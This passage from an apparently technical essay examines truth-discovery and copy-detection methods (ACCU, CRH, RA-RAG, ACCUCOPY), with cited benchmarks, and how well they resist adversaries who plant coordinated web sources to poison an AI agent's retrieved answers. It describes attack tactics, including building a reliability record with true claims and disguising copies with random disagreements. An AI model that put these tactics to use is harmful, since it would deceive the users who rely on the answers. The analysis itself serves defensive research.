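S3's vote counts in favour of BEA even though S3 is wrong more often than right. Under ACCU's assumptions, wrong sources scatter over many false values, so even a poor source is more likely to state the true value than any particular false one, as long as its reliability exceeds 1/(1 + n). Such a vote gets more weight as n grows. With n at 100, which Dong and colleagues used for a test on bookshops, S3's ratio would be 66.7 instead of 3.3. But an adversary who controls several sources has no reason to vary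 their false values. If they all state the same false value, ACCU counts their agreement as strong evidence that the value is true.

The method does help with ordinary errors. The bookshop test compared author lists from 877 online sellers with the covers of 100 books. Voting got 71% of the lists right, ACCU got 79%, and a version that also discounts copied claims did even better.

### CRH

ACCU treats any two values that don't match exactly as completely different, which suits employers better than temperatures. CRH, short for Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data (2014), uses a measure of distance instead. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, give its form for numerical claims. CRH chooses the values and the source weights together so as to minimise

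Σ w · D, subject to Σ exp(−w) = 1

where w is a source's weight and D is the total distance between its claims and the chosen values. The constraint stops the algorithm from setting all the weights to zero. CRH alternates between two steps. It sets each item's value to the weighted average of the claims, then updates each source's weight:

w = log(total distance of all sources / distance of this source)

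A source that contributes a tenth of the total distance gets a weight of log 10, about 2.3, while one that contributes half gets log 2, about 0.7. For names and other categories, the distance can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, which turns the weighted average into a weighted vote.

The formula gives more weight to sources that stay close to the algorithm's own output. The extra weight then pulls the output closer to those sources' other claims.

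### Stock prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, tested these methods on data they expected to be fairly clean. They collected figures on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites on each weekday of July 2011, and times and gates for 1,200 flights from 38 websites throughout December 2011. They matched differently named fields by hand, converted the values to common formats and ignored small differences, such as times up to ten minutes apart.

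The sites still disagreed on 83% of the stock items in a one-day sample and on 39% of the flight items. Excluding one site that had stopped updating lowered the stock figure to 63%. The researchers then examined 25 items of each kind to find out why the sites disagreed.

| Cause of disagreement | Stock | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 52% | 33% |
| Outdated data | 34% | 11% |
| Apparent error | 14% | 56% |

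Some sites reported when a plane left the gate and others when it took off. If reliability is estimated from agreement, a site that always reports take-off times can get a lower score even if every figure is correct. Bloomberg's accuracy on stocks was only 83%, possibly because it defined some statistics differently from other sites.

Simple voting gave the right value for 90.8% of the stock items and 86.4% of the flight items. When the researchers kept only one site from each group that shared data, those figures rose to 92.3% and 92.7%. The best truth-discovery method for stocks reached 93.0%, and a different method was best for flights, at 94.3%. PooledInvestment, a scheme in which sources "invest" their reliability in their claims, came third on flights and second to last on stocks.

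The researchers also gave each method source reliabilities they had measured against the reference answers, so it didn't have to estimate them. This test is the most directly relevant to premise 1.

| Method | Stock, estimated | Stock, measured | Flight, estimated | Flight, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 90.8% | n/a | 86.4% | n/a |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 92.3% | 79.3% | 95.7% |
| ACCU | 89.9% | 91.0% | 86.8% | 91.0% |
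| Investment | 76.4% | 92.4% | 75.4% | 94.5% |
| ACCU with value formats and a reliability per attribute | 93.0% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 95.2% |
| ACCUCOPY (discounts copied claims) | 89.2% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 96.0% |

With measured reliabilities, every method beat voting on both sets of data. With estimated ones, many did worse than voting. TruthFinder scored more than 16 percentage points lower on flights with estimated reliabilities than with measured ones, so the problem was its estimates rather than how it combined claims. The estimates were wrong on flights because groups of sites copied the same wrong values. The methods accepted those values and rated the sites highly, which reduced the weight of the sites with the right values.

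Ordinary data sharing among these websites, without any attack, was enough to make the reliability estimates harmful. A coordinated group of planted sources would deliberately produce the same pattern. ACCUCOPY avoided the problem on the flight data, but on the stock data it did worse than voting because it treated nearly identical correct figures as shared errors.

Adding sources often made the results worse. The researchers added sites one at a time, starting with those that had the best combination of coverage and accuracy. Most methods performed best with five stock sites or nine flight sites, then got worse as more were added. An agent may therefore do better with a few good sources than with every source it can find, if it can tell which ones are good.

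The stock results call for some caution because the reference answers came from a vote among five popular financial sites. The flight data is a better test because its reference answers came from the airlines.

### Is there a best method?

Waguih and Berti-Équille compared twelve methods with voting on five real data sets. The best method for each set beat voting by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The gain was 9.1 points on flights and 0.2 on biographical facts from Wikipedia. These gains overstate the benefit, because five different methods won and a user couldn't have known in advance which one to pick.

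They also generated synthetic data with 50 sources and 1,000 items, so that they knew every true value. When most sources were right most of the time, nearly all the methods scored close to 100%. The methods work best where voting also works well, so these scores are only weak evidence that they would be useful as a defence.

Singleton and Booth approached the question without data. In *Towards an Axiomatic Approach to Truth Discovery* (2022), they asked what rules any reasonable method should obey, much as theorists of voting do for elections. Four of their axioms, in rough terms, are:

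- **Symmetry:** renaming the sources, items or values makes no difference to the result.
- **Monotonicity:** extra support for a value helps it.
- **Coherence:** sources with more believable claims rank higher, and so do claims with more trustworthy sources.
- **Independence of items:** the ranking of an item's values depends only on the claims about that item.

They proved that no method can satisfy all four. They also found that a well-known method broke some of the more basic axioms.

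Voting judges the Carey row on its own, so it can't use S1's record on the other researchers. Truth discovery breaks the tie by using that record, which means the items are no longer judged independently. An adversary can then also influence the answer about Carey through claims about Stonebraker and Halevy.

### RA-RAG

These methods all start from a table of claims, but a retrieval system has only documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes RA-RAG, which builds the table by asking every source the same questions.

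The system keeps each source's documents separate. For every question, it retrieves the three most relevant documents from one source at a time, and a language model answers from those alone or replies "I don't know". A second model checks whether the documents support the answer and changes it to "I don't know" if they don't. The system then groups two answers together if each implies the other, so "November 2018" and "11/2018" count as one value.

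To estimate reliability, RA-RAG runs a set of test questions without known answers. All sources start with a weight of 1. The system finds the answer with the most weight for each question, then recalculates each source's reliability and weight:

A = answers that match the winning answers / answers other than "I don't know"

w = N · A − 1

Here N is the number of sources. The steps repeat until the weights settle. For a new question, the system starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until it has four usable answers, then takes a weighted vote among them.

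One of the paper's examples asks when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Of six sources, three gave no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave the correct answer, November 2017. The two wrong sources had estimated reliabilities of .26 and .32, which gave them a combined weight of 1.48. The correct source had an estimated reliability of .89 and a weight of 4.34, so weighted voting chose 2017, while majority voting chose 2018.

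Without the check on unsupported answers, a source could earn reliability for facts it had never stated. When the retrieved documents were irrelevant, Llama 3 8B still answered 26% of one set of trivia questions correctly, apparently from memory. In a test with one good source and four bad ones that covered few of the questions, the check raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%.

The main test used nine simulated sources, each with documents on about 60% of the questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. Hwang and colleagues used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 others to test the result. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B:

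| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Majority voting | RA-RAG | Voting with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did as well as a system given the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were bad, so it seems not to need an honest majority.

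The result depends on how the researchers built the bad sources. For each question they prepared nine wrong answers, and each bad source picked one at random, independently of the others. Two good sources that covered the same question gave the same answer about 81% of the time, compared with about 10% for two bad sources or for a good source and a bad one. Even if only two sources were good, they would stand out because they agreed with each other much more often than any other pair did.

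If the bad sources had all used the same wrong answer to each question, they would have agreed with one another about 82% of the time. With seven of them, the algorithm would have rated the bad sources as reliable and the two good ones as unreliable. The test more closely resembles nine careless websites than one attacker controlling seven, although Hwang and colleagues call it a worst case and describe the bad sources as malicious.

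They also tested the method on real sources, using Google News for comparison. It estimated the reliability of two politicians' claims at .175 and .539, against .165 and .606 according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an account on X that posts breaking news, it estimated .660 against .738. These are good estimates, but PolitiFact selects claims that need checking, and the press covers those heavily. The researchers acknowledge that specialised topics are still difficult for the method because there are fewer sources to compare. Attackers also do best on topics that few other sources cover.

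### When truth and falsehood can trade places

Coordinated errors are a problem for any method that relies only on the table of claims, including RA-RAG. If seven of nine sources share the same false answers and two state the truth, the table looks exactly as it would if the seven were right and the two shared an error. The method must give the same answers in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

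When each item has only two possible values, swapping the true and false value of every item and replacing each source's reliability A with 1 − A leaves the observed claims exactly as probable as before. The data therefore can't be used to tell which version is correct. Methods rely on an assumption instead, usually by starting every source at a reliability such as .8, which amounts to assuming that most sources are mostly right.

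With more possible values, honest errors tend to scatter while correct answers coincide, and this gives a method something to work with. Shared errors take it away again, as the full table of five researchers shows. If ACCU starts all five sources at .8, with n at 5 and no correction for copying, its estimates approach these figures:

| Source | Actual share of correct claims | ACCU's estimate |
|---|---|---|
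| S1 | 1.0 | .4 |
| S2 | .6 | .2 |
| S3 | .4 | 1.0 |
| S4 | .4 | 1.0 |
| S5 | .2 | .8 |

S1, the only source with no errors, gets less than half the estimated reliability of S3. The method also assigns its wrong answers more confidence than voting would justify, since each round gives S3 and its copies more weight. Dong and colleagues warn that an algorithm must account for copying from the start, because otherwise a source with many copies can dominate the first round.

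Even an example meant to show the strength of truth discovery runs into the same problem. The survey by Li and colleagues uses three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
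| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

According to the survey, truth discovery returns Source 2's answer in every row, including Hawaii for Obama, which the other two sources outvote. Those answers are all correct, but the claims alone give no reason to prefer Source 2 to Source 3. The two sources agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama. Swapping Source 2 with Source 3, and Washington with Obama, leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. The evidence for Hawaii is therefore as strong as the evidence for Maryland, Source 3's answer for Washington. A method that starts with equal weights and treats sources and rows symmetrically must accept both answers or neither. To prefer Source 2, it would need information from outside the table.

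Waguih and Berti-Équille's experiments support this reasoning. In one group of synthetic tests, 80% of the sources always stated false values and 20% always stated true ones. When each item had only a few competing values, most methods did worse than random guessing, with precision between 10% and 40%. Results improved as the number of competing values rose and the false claims could spread across more of them. An attacker who wants a particular false answer would keep the number of competing values low.

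A source's agreement with others indicates its reliability if most of the weight belongs to sources that are right, or if the wrong ones disagree with each other. An agent can't safely assume either condition when one person may have written several of the documents.

Li, Dong and colleagues suggest starting with each source's reliability as measured on a sample of questions with known answers, and their results with measured reliabilities show how much this could help. An agent's operator could, for instance, check each website against a few hundred facts from official records. The measurements would still show only how accurate each website was on those facts.

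### Earning weight with true claims

A typical planted page has no track record to check. Under ACCU, the reliability of a source with a single claim is the probability of that claim, so the estimate adds no information. A patient adversary can do better by building a track record first.

An adversary can earn a high reliability estimate by repeating true values, which are easy to find. Suppose that a website states 49 facts correctly and lies about one. If its estimated reliability is .98, its ratio under ACCU with n = 5 is 245, while an honest but less careful site with a reliability of .9 has a ratio of 45. If only these two sites conflicted, ACCU would favor the lie. Two such honest sites would outvote it, since 45 × 45 is 2,025, but the adversary could then add a second site.

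Researchers have studied this behaviour mainly in crowdsourcing, where a company pays many people to label the same items and uses truth discovery to combine their answers. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao et al., 2018) describes how malicious workers can attack the Dawid–Skene model. They lie where a lie can change the result. Where it is unlikely to, they agree with honest workers, which raises their estimated reliability.

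Fang and colleagues extended this kind of attack to numerical answers. In one data set, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers added malicious workers who tried to shift the final ratings of 60 texts as far as possible. In the strongest version, the attacker knew the method and all the honest ratings. The malicious ratings had to stay within the range of the honest ones so that a simple outlier check would not catch them.

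When malicious workers made up 10% of the total, the attack produced an average error of 93.69 under CRH. This error is the squared distance from the rating before the attack, so the typical shift was noticeable but moderate, at about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. The effect on the weights is more worrying, because with 20% malicious workers, CRH gave them higher weights than the honest ones. On texts where the attack had little chance of success, the malicious workers gave much the same ratings as the honest workers, and the weight they earned there made the attack more effective on other texts.

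Random ratings from the same number of workers did far less damage. A test with random errors, like the one for RA-RAG, is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would withstand an attack designed with that method in mind.

Fang and colleagues proposed two defences:

- **Median of weighted averages:** The system sorts the workers who rated an item by their ratings and divides them into groups. It takes the weighted average within each group and uses the median of these averages as the answer, so a few extreme groups have little effect.
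- **Removal of influential workers:** The system measures how much its answers would change without each worker, then removes the workers whose absence would change them most.

Removal and the median both reduced the damage, and removal worked better. But removal assumes that the operator knows an attack is under way and what share of the workers are malicious, which an agent searching the web would not know. It could also discard an honest source that is the only one to contradict a shared error, since such a source may have a large influence too. The median needs no such knowledge, but it weakens as the malicious share grows. With 30% malicious workers, its average squared error on a set of temperature forecasts was still 14.57, which is a root-mean-square error of about 3.8 degrees. The median also requires values that can be ordered, so it cannot be used on names such as MIT, Berkeley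 and Microsoft.

The attacks in these tests targeted the original methods and did not account for the defences. An adversary who knew that the system removed influential workers could spread the same influence across more workers, but would need to control more accounts.

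## Independence between sources and the detection of copying

In the five-source example, ACCU rated S3 and S4 as perfectly reliable because it treated three sources with the same mistakes as independent. It made the same error with flight sites that copied from one another. A method has to determine how many of the agreeing sources reached their claims independently before it can treat their agreement as evidence.

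### What independence means

Two sources are independent if, given the true value, one source's errors don't help predict the other's. If two independent websites are each wrong on 20% of items, they are both wrong on 4% of them. If they are both wrong on 10% instead, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

The definition mentions the true value because accurate sources agree with each other even when neither copies, as S1 and S2 do, so agreement alone is poor evidence of dependence. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) lists other ways similarity can mislead. Two science-fiction fans may agree in their ratings of all the Star Wars films because they have similar tastes. A slow but independent source can look like a copier because it always publishes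 after the others. A real copier may take only part of another site's data and so look quite different from it overall.

Dependence can even produce disagreement. In an example from Berti-Equille and colleagues, one film reviewer dislikes another's taste so much that he gives every film the opposite rating. His ratings carry no information about the films, but in a simple count they cancel the other reviewer's ratings.

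An agent cannot measure independence by counting domain names, owners or distinct phrasings. Two newspapers with different owners may print the same agency report, so that any error in it appears in both, while a single statistics office may run two surveys with separate samples, whose sampling errors are independent. Wording is also a poor guide. A language model can restate one article in ten styles, which gives ten texts with one origin, while two thermometers that both show 21°C produce identical text from separate measurements.

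### What correlation costs

A standard formula converts n correlated sources into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two sources. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. For two sources that are each wrong 20% of the time, a correlation of .3 means both are wrong 8.8% of the time instead of 4%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to work on voting by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). The formula comes from the variance of an average. Correlated votes fluctuate together, so averaging them removes less noise.

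| Number of sources | r = .1 | r = .3 | r = .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 |

If the correlation r between sources is .3, ten sources count as 2.7 independent ones and a hundred count as 3.3, so an agent that reads the extra ninety gains the equivalent of about half an independent source. However many sources it reads, the total cannot exceed 1/r.

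Kohli (2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the number of independent votes in a panel of language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was .391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and combining their votes with the Dawid–Skene model. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

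The items came from a collection chosen for studying human disagreement, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about two on a different kind of test. None of these models copied from another during the test, so sources can share errors without any contact. An agent that asks several models to check a claim should expect much less than one extra vote from each.

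### Juries with correlated voters

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classical basis for the hope that many sources can outweigh a few bad ones. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the theorem applies when voters choose independently between two options and all have the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority of an odd-numbered group then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

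If three independent voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 78.4% for p = 0.7. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, represents correlation by letting the voters' shared probability of being right vary from case to case. In this model, the majority's accuracy falls steadily as the correlation rises, until three perfectly correlated voters are no more accurate than one.

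In that model, a correlation of .3 lowers the figure for three voters from 78.4% to 73.2%, so most of the gain over a single voter disappears. Even an unlimited number of such voters would be right only about 77% of the time, slightly less often than three independent ones. (These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't measurements.)

Later jury theorems replace independence with weaker conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove the more modest result that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a large group can still converge on the right answer under a suitable voting rule if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows.

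That condition is plausible for a large electorate in which people mostly influence their neighbours, but much less so for a set of web pages that an adversary keeps adding to. If half the sources always follow one person's instructions, the average covariance stays high however large the set becomes. Averaging over many items can also hide the problem, because an attacker only needs their sites to be wrong together on one item.

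### Detecting copying through shared errors

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a calculation that uses shared mistakes as evidence of copying. For every pair of sources, the calculation compares how probable their claims would be if the sources were independent with how probable they would be if one copied from the other.

The model keeps ACCU's assumptions, with A₁ and A₂ as the two sources' reliabilities. It adds a copy rate, c, the probability that a copier takes a given value from its original instead of finding it independently. The table gives the probability of each outcome for one item when the second source copies from the first.

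| Outcome | If independent | If source 2 copies source 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same true value | A₁A₂ | cA₁ + (1 − c)A₁A₂ |
| Same false value | (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n | c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n |
| Different values | the remainder, R | (1 − c)R |

The model multiplies these probabilities over all items both sources cover. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the results with a prior probability of copying.

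For example, S3 and S4 in the five-source table share two true values (MIT for Stonebraker and Microsoft Research for Bernstein) and three false ones. Let both have a reliability of .4, with n = 5 and a copy rate of .8.

| Evidence | If independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| Each shared true value | .4 × .4 = .16 | .8 × .4 + .2 × .16 = .352 |
| Each shared false value | .6 × .6 / 5 = .072 | .8 × .6 + .2 × .072 = .494 |
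| All five items | .16² × .072³ = .0000096 | .352² × .494³ = .015 |

The claims are more than 1,500 times as probable under copying as under independence. If copying and independence were equally likely beforehand, the probability of independence is now .0006. Most of the evidence comes from the shared errors. Each shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by 6.9, and each shared true value by only 2.2.

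S1 and S2 also share three values, but all three are true, and the sources differ on the other two items. Each difference divides the odds of copying by five. Dong and colleagues put the probability that the two sources are independent at .92, given reliabilities of .97 and .6.

### Which source copied

The same equations give some evidence of which source copied from the other. Copied values are as reliable as the source they came from, so a source is probably the copier if its shared claims are much more or less accurate than its other claims. S1 and S2 share only true values, which fits S1's record better than S2's. If one copied from the other, S2 is about three times as likely as S1 to be the copier.

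Often the data can't show which source copied the other. S3 and S4 make identical claims, so the algorithm's final estimate was .49 for each direction. The direction doesn't matter for a simple count, since two sources with one origin deserve about one vote whichever came first. It matters more when the votes carry different weights.

### The discounted vote and ACCUCOPY

Ignoring a copier altogether would waste information, because it may have found some of its values itself. The algorithm therefore keeps the part of each vote that is probably independent. It takes the sources that state a value one at a time and multiplies each vote by

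I = product of (1 − c · P) over the sources already counted for that value

where P is the probability of copying between the two sources, in either direction. Take three sources that agree, with a copying probability of .4 between each pair and a copy rate of .8. They count as 1, .68 and .46, or 2.14 votes in total. An exact calculation over every possible arrangement of copying gives 2.08, but it becomes impractical when there are many sources.

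If copying is certain, three sources count as 1 + .2 + .04 = 1.24 votes. Further copies can never raise the total above 1.25, so a thousand copies add hardly more than two copies do. Copy detection could therefore defeat an adversary who relies on the number of sources, as long as it recognises the copies.

ACCUCOPY combines the discount with ACCU's estimates of reliability:

1. Give every source the same reliability and every value the same probability.
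2. Estimate the probability of copying for each pair of sources.
3. Score each value as ACCU does, but with each source's weight multiplied by I.
4. Update the reliabilities as ACCU does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the reliabilities settle.

The loop may never settle, because a change in the accepted values can reverse the apparent direction of copying, which can then change the values back. The algorithm stops if it detects this oscillation.

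In the example of the five researchers, the method corrects an early error. After one round, BEA still leads UCI as Carey's employer, with a score of 2.0 to 1.61, but UCI overtakes it in the fourth round. By the eleventh, the estimated reliabilities of S1 to S5 are .97, .61, .40, .40 and .21, almost exactly their true shares of correct claims. Without copy detection, ACCU estimated the reliability of S1 at .4 and S3 at 1.0.

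### The bookstore study

The main real-world test was the bookshop study in which ACCU did better than voting. Dong and colleagues used data from AbeBooks, an online marketplace, covering 877 bookstores, 1,263 computer-science books and 24,364 listings, each with a list of authors. Precision here is the share of the 100 checked books for which a method chose the correct author list.

| Method | Precision | Running time |
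|---|---|---|
| Voting | .71 | 0.2 seconds |
| Reliability only (ACCU) | .79 | 1.1 seconds |
| Copying only | .83 | 28.3 seconds |
| Both (ACCUCOPY) | .87 | 185.8 seconds |
| Both, plus similarity between values | .89 | 197.5 seconds |

Copy detection alone improved on voting more than reliability alone did, and the two together did better than either. ACCUCOPY and voting disagreed on 143 books in the data. ACCUCOPY was right about 119 of them, voting was right about 15, and both were wrong about the other nine.

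The stores that others copied were not especially accurate. Ten stores each appeared to have more than ten copiers, and voting among those ten alone gave a precision of only .58. A source may be widely repeated because it is large rather than because it is accurate.

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 385,000 pairs of stores (2,916) had at least ten books in common. Of these, the version that also considers similarity flagged 508 as probably dependent. The algorithm had very little evidence about most of the other pairs. The gain in precision shows that a few well-connected stores caused much of the error here, and that finding those stores was enough to reduce it. An adversary's sites would more likely be among the pairs that share almost nothing.

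Checking for copying also takes time. *Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues, reports that it can make truth discovery take ten to a hundred times as long. A database company can run such a job overnight, but a user waiting for an agent's answer probably can't wait that long.

### Hidden origins

The bookstore study had no record of who copied from whom, so it tested the final answers but not how accurately it detected copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2010) came closer to testing detection in *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources*. They collected data on 30 US cities from 18 weather websites and identified 14 copying relationships from published credits, page code and manual comparison.

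The original pairwise method found only 43% of these relationships, and half of the ones it reported were wrong. One reason is that two sites that both take their data from a third have errors in common, so they look like copier and original. The newer method tests whether the overlap between two sites would still be surprising given their known links to other sites. It also uses formatting as evidence and accounts for whether a site copies whole records at a time. Its precision and recall were both .79.

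The older method is better at discounting votes than its low scores suggest. Two sites with a common origin are not independent, even if neither copied the other, so a method can mislabel their relationship and still apply the right discount. But the older method also missed more than half of the listed relationships, and each missed one leaves extra votes in the count.

Two of the suppliers in the weather study were missing from the data. An agent would normally have the same gap, because it gets a handful of search results and rarely the press release or database behind them. Copy detection can only infer from the claims that they share an origin, and tracing a claim to that origin requires provenance records.

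### Correlation without copying

Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Fusing Data with Correlations*, extended the analysis to sources that have similar errors for reasons other than copying. In their example, five programs extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Four of them extract the false triple that Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts, the judge who administered his oath of office. Three of the four use similar extraction rules. Assuming the programs are independent gives the triple a .62 probability of being correct. Accounting for the correlation lowers it to .37, so the method rejects the triple.

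They measure correlation separately for true and false claims. Sources that overlap heavily on true claims but make separate mistakes deserve extra confidence when they agree, but copy detection may mistake them for copiers and discount them. On a version of the bookstore data, copy detection had a precision of .97 but a recall of .82, so it discarded nearly a fifth of the true values. In the same data, the groups of stores that were correlated on true values shared almost no stores with the groups correlated on false ones.

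The richer model needs training examples with known answers, and the number of quantities to estimate roughly doubles with each additional source. Ten sources require 2,046, although approximations reduce this. The model improved the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 5.2% over the same method without correlations. This gain is useful to a company cleaning a stable set of databases, but an agent that meets new websites with every question would lack the history to estimate these correlations.

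### How accepted values change the evidence

Copy detection depends on knowing which shared values are false, and truth discovery is supposed to find that out. Even for a single claim, whether the shared value is false can greatly change the estimated probability of copying. This happens, for example, when two sources of reliability .8 share one value, with n = 5, a copy rate of .8 and an even prior.

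| Status of the shared value | If independent | If one copies the other | Probability of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be false | .008 | .162 | .05 |
| Accepted as true | .64 | .768 | .45 |

The two sources make the same claim in both rows. If the method treats the claim as false, it calculates that one source almost certainly copied the other. If it treats the claim as true, the agreement provides almost no evidence of copying, so the method gives both sources nearly full votes, which in turn support the claim.

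The algorithm reduces this risk by considering both possibilities in the first round. In the example of the five researchers, an early version without reliability weights initially gave a probability of .87 that S1 and S2 were dependent, because they shared three values that might all have been false. The probability fell to .18 once that version had accepted those values as true.

In the first round, however, Google only narrowly beat UW as Halevy's employer, with 1.30 votes from S1 and S2 against 1.24 from S3, S4 and S5. One more source for UW, even one that the algorithm rated as only slightly independent, would have reversed the result.

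The same equations, with reliabilities of .8, give S1 and S2 a .94 probability of being independent if their three shared values count as true. If the algorithm instead accepted the false values UWisc for DeWitt and UW for Halevy, two of the shared values would count as shared errors and the probability would drop to .05. The two honest sources would then look like copiers because they agree on the true values, and their combined vote would shrink from almost two to about 1.24.

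Honest sources can also be mistaken for copiers, even without an adversary. Several sites may independently list a person's former employer as current because each is out of date. The basic model assumes that every false value is equally likely, so this agreement counts as strong evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues propose an extension for false values that occur more often than others, but it requires an estimate of how common such values are.

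### Copy detection against an adaptive adversary

Premise 2, that a method can detect dependence between sources, is most plausible when copies are crude and plentiful. The sites in a network like Pravda republish thousands of the same stories, and reliable sources will already have refuted some of the claims they share. Copy detection should be good at discounting such a network.

An adversary who knows the method can avoid leaving that evidence. The estimates below come from the model's equations, with n = 5, a copy rate of .8 and an even prior, not from experiments.

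If planted sites share only the targeted claim, detecting the copying depends on whether the claim is already known to be false, as the previous table shows. More than 99% of pairs of honest bookstores had fewer than ten books in common, so a small overlap isn't suspicious in itself. An agent could look for more overlap by querying each site about other items, but many pages make only one relevant claim.

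Publishing true claims gives an adversary's sites a good record and adds little evidence of copying. At a reliability of .8, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2. At .98 the factor is only 1.02, because nearly perfect sources should agree anyway. Sites that cover different true facts avoid even this small increase. But a good record works against the adversary if the method recognises the targeted claim as false, because sharing that claim then multiplies the odds of copying between two sites by about 200 at a reliability of .98, compared with 20 at .8.

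Disagreements on other items hide copying more directly. Each one divides the odds of copying by five, so at a reliability of .8, two disagreements more than cancel one shared value that the method has identified as false, raising the probability of independence from .05 to .55. Because at least one of two conflicting claims must be wrong, disagreements also lower reliability, but only slightly if they concern obscure items that no other source covers.

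Dong and colleagues tested such disguises in a simulation with 25 other sources, five of them independent. A group of falsifiers all gave the same false value for a targeted item. On other items, the copiers either took the value of one leading falsifier or picked a value at random. When they copied the leader exactly, even 1,000 falsifiers failed. Six falsifiers succeeded when the copiers picked half of these values at random, and four succeeded when the copiers picked a fifth at random and the leader was right on every item except the target.

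The researchers concluded that their models "can effectively prevent falsification in most cases". That is fair for exact copying and for some attempts to falsify several items at once. But it overstates the protection against an adversary who knows the method and wants to change one answer, which is the case that matters most for a targeted attack on an agent. The same simulation suggests that the method makes careless attacks considerably harder, so an operator with a suitable table of claims would still be better off using it.

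These falsifiers were simulated columns in a database, and real planted pages may be easier or harder to recognise. Pages written by one person may share a hosting company, a publication date or a layout, which copy detection could use as further evidence. The 2010 weather study used formatting in this way, but an adversary also controls the formatting and can easily vary it with a language model.

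### Making an honest source look like a copier

An adversary may also try to turn copy detection against honest sources. The simplest attempt is to plant a site that copies an honest one on everything except the targeted item, but this achieves little. The two sites together get slightly more than one vote on the values they share, and the discount doesn't apply to the targeted item because it only affects sources that agree.

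The result is worse if the method gets the direction of copying wrong. Suppose an honest site has an estimated reliability of .9 and a poor site .5. The poor site has copied two of the honest site's rare errors, and the sites have little else in common. The model attributes shared errors to the source that makes more errors overall, so it assigns a probability above .9 that the honest site copied from the poor one.

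Now suppose both sites state the true value of a third item. If only the honest site made a claim, that value would have a ratio of 45 and ACCU would put its probability at .90. With the poor site counted first and the honest site's weight cut by four fifths, the combined ratio is about 11 and the probability is .68. Adding a source that supports the true value has lowered that value's probability, which violates the monotonicity axiom that Singleton and Booth proposed for any reasonable method.

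This example is also calculated from the equations. It depends on recognising the two errors as errors, and a larger overlap between the sites could correct the mistake. But the weather study suggests that the direction of copying is hard to establish in practice. Of the five copying relationships with a documented direction, Dong and colleagues detected four but got the direction right for only two.

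An operator can limit the damage by ignoring which source copied which and giving any suspected group the weight of its most reliable member. In the example, the true value would then keep its ratio of 45. This doesn't help when a false value is selected in the first round and makes several honest sources look like one group, because they would still share about one vote.

The official records that an operator could use to measure reliability would also help with that second problem. An error on an item the records cover would count as an error no matter how many sources made it, and honest sources that gave the right value would not look like copiers. But the adversary's sites can also give the right values for items in public records. The only false value those sites share may then be the one on the targeted item, for which the operator has no record.

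## False identities: one adversary posing as many sources

Truth-discovery methods give each source some weight, so an adversary can gain weight by creating more sources. Copy detection prevents this only if the new sources leave evidence of a common origin, which a careful adversary can avoid. The defence then depends on premise 3, that distinct names are distinct sources, which is reasonable only where identities are hard to obtain or limited in number.

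### Why identities need a price

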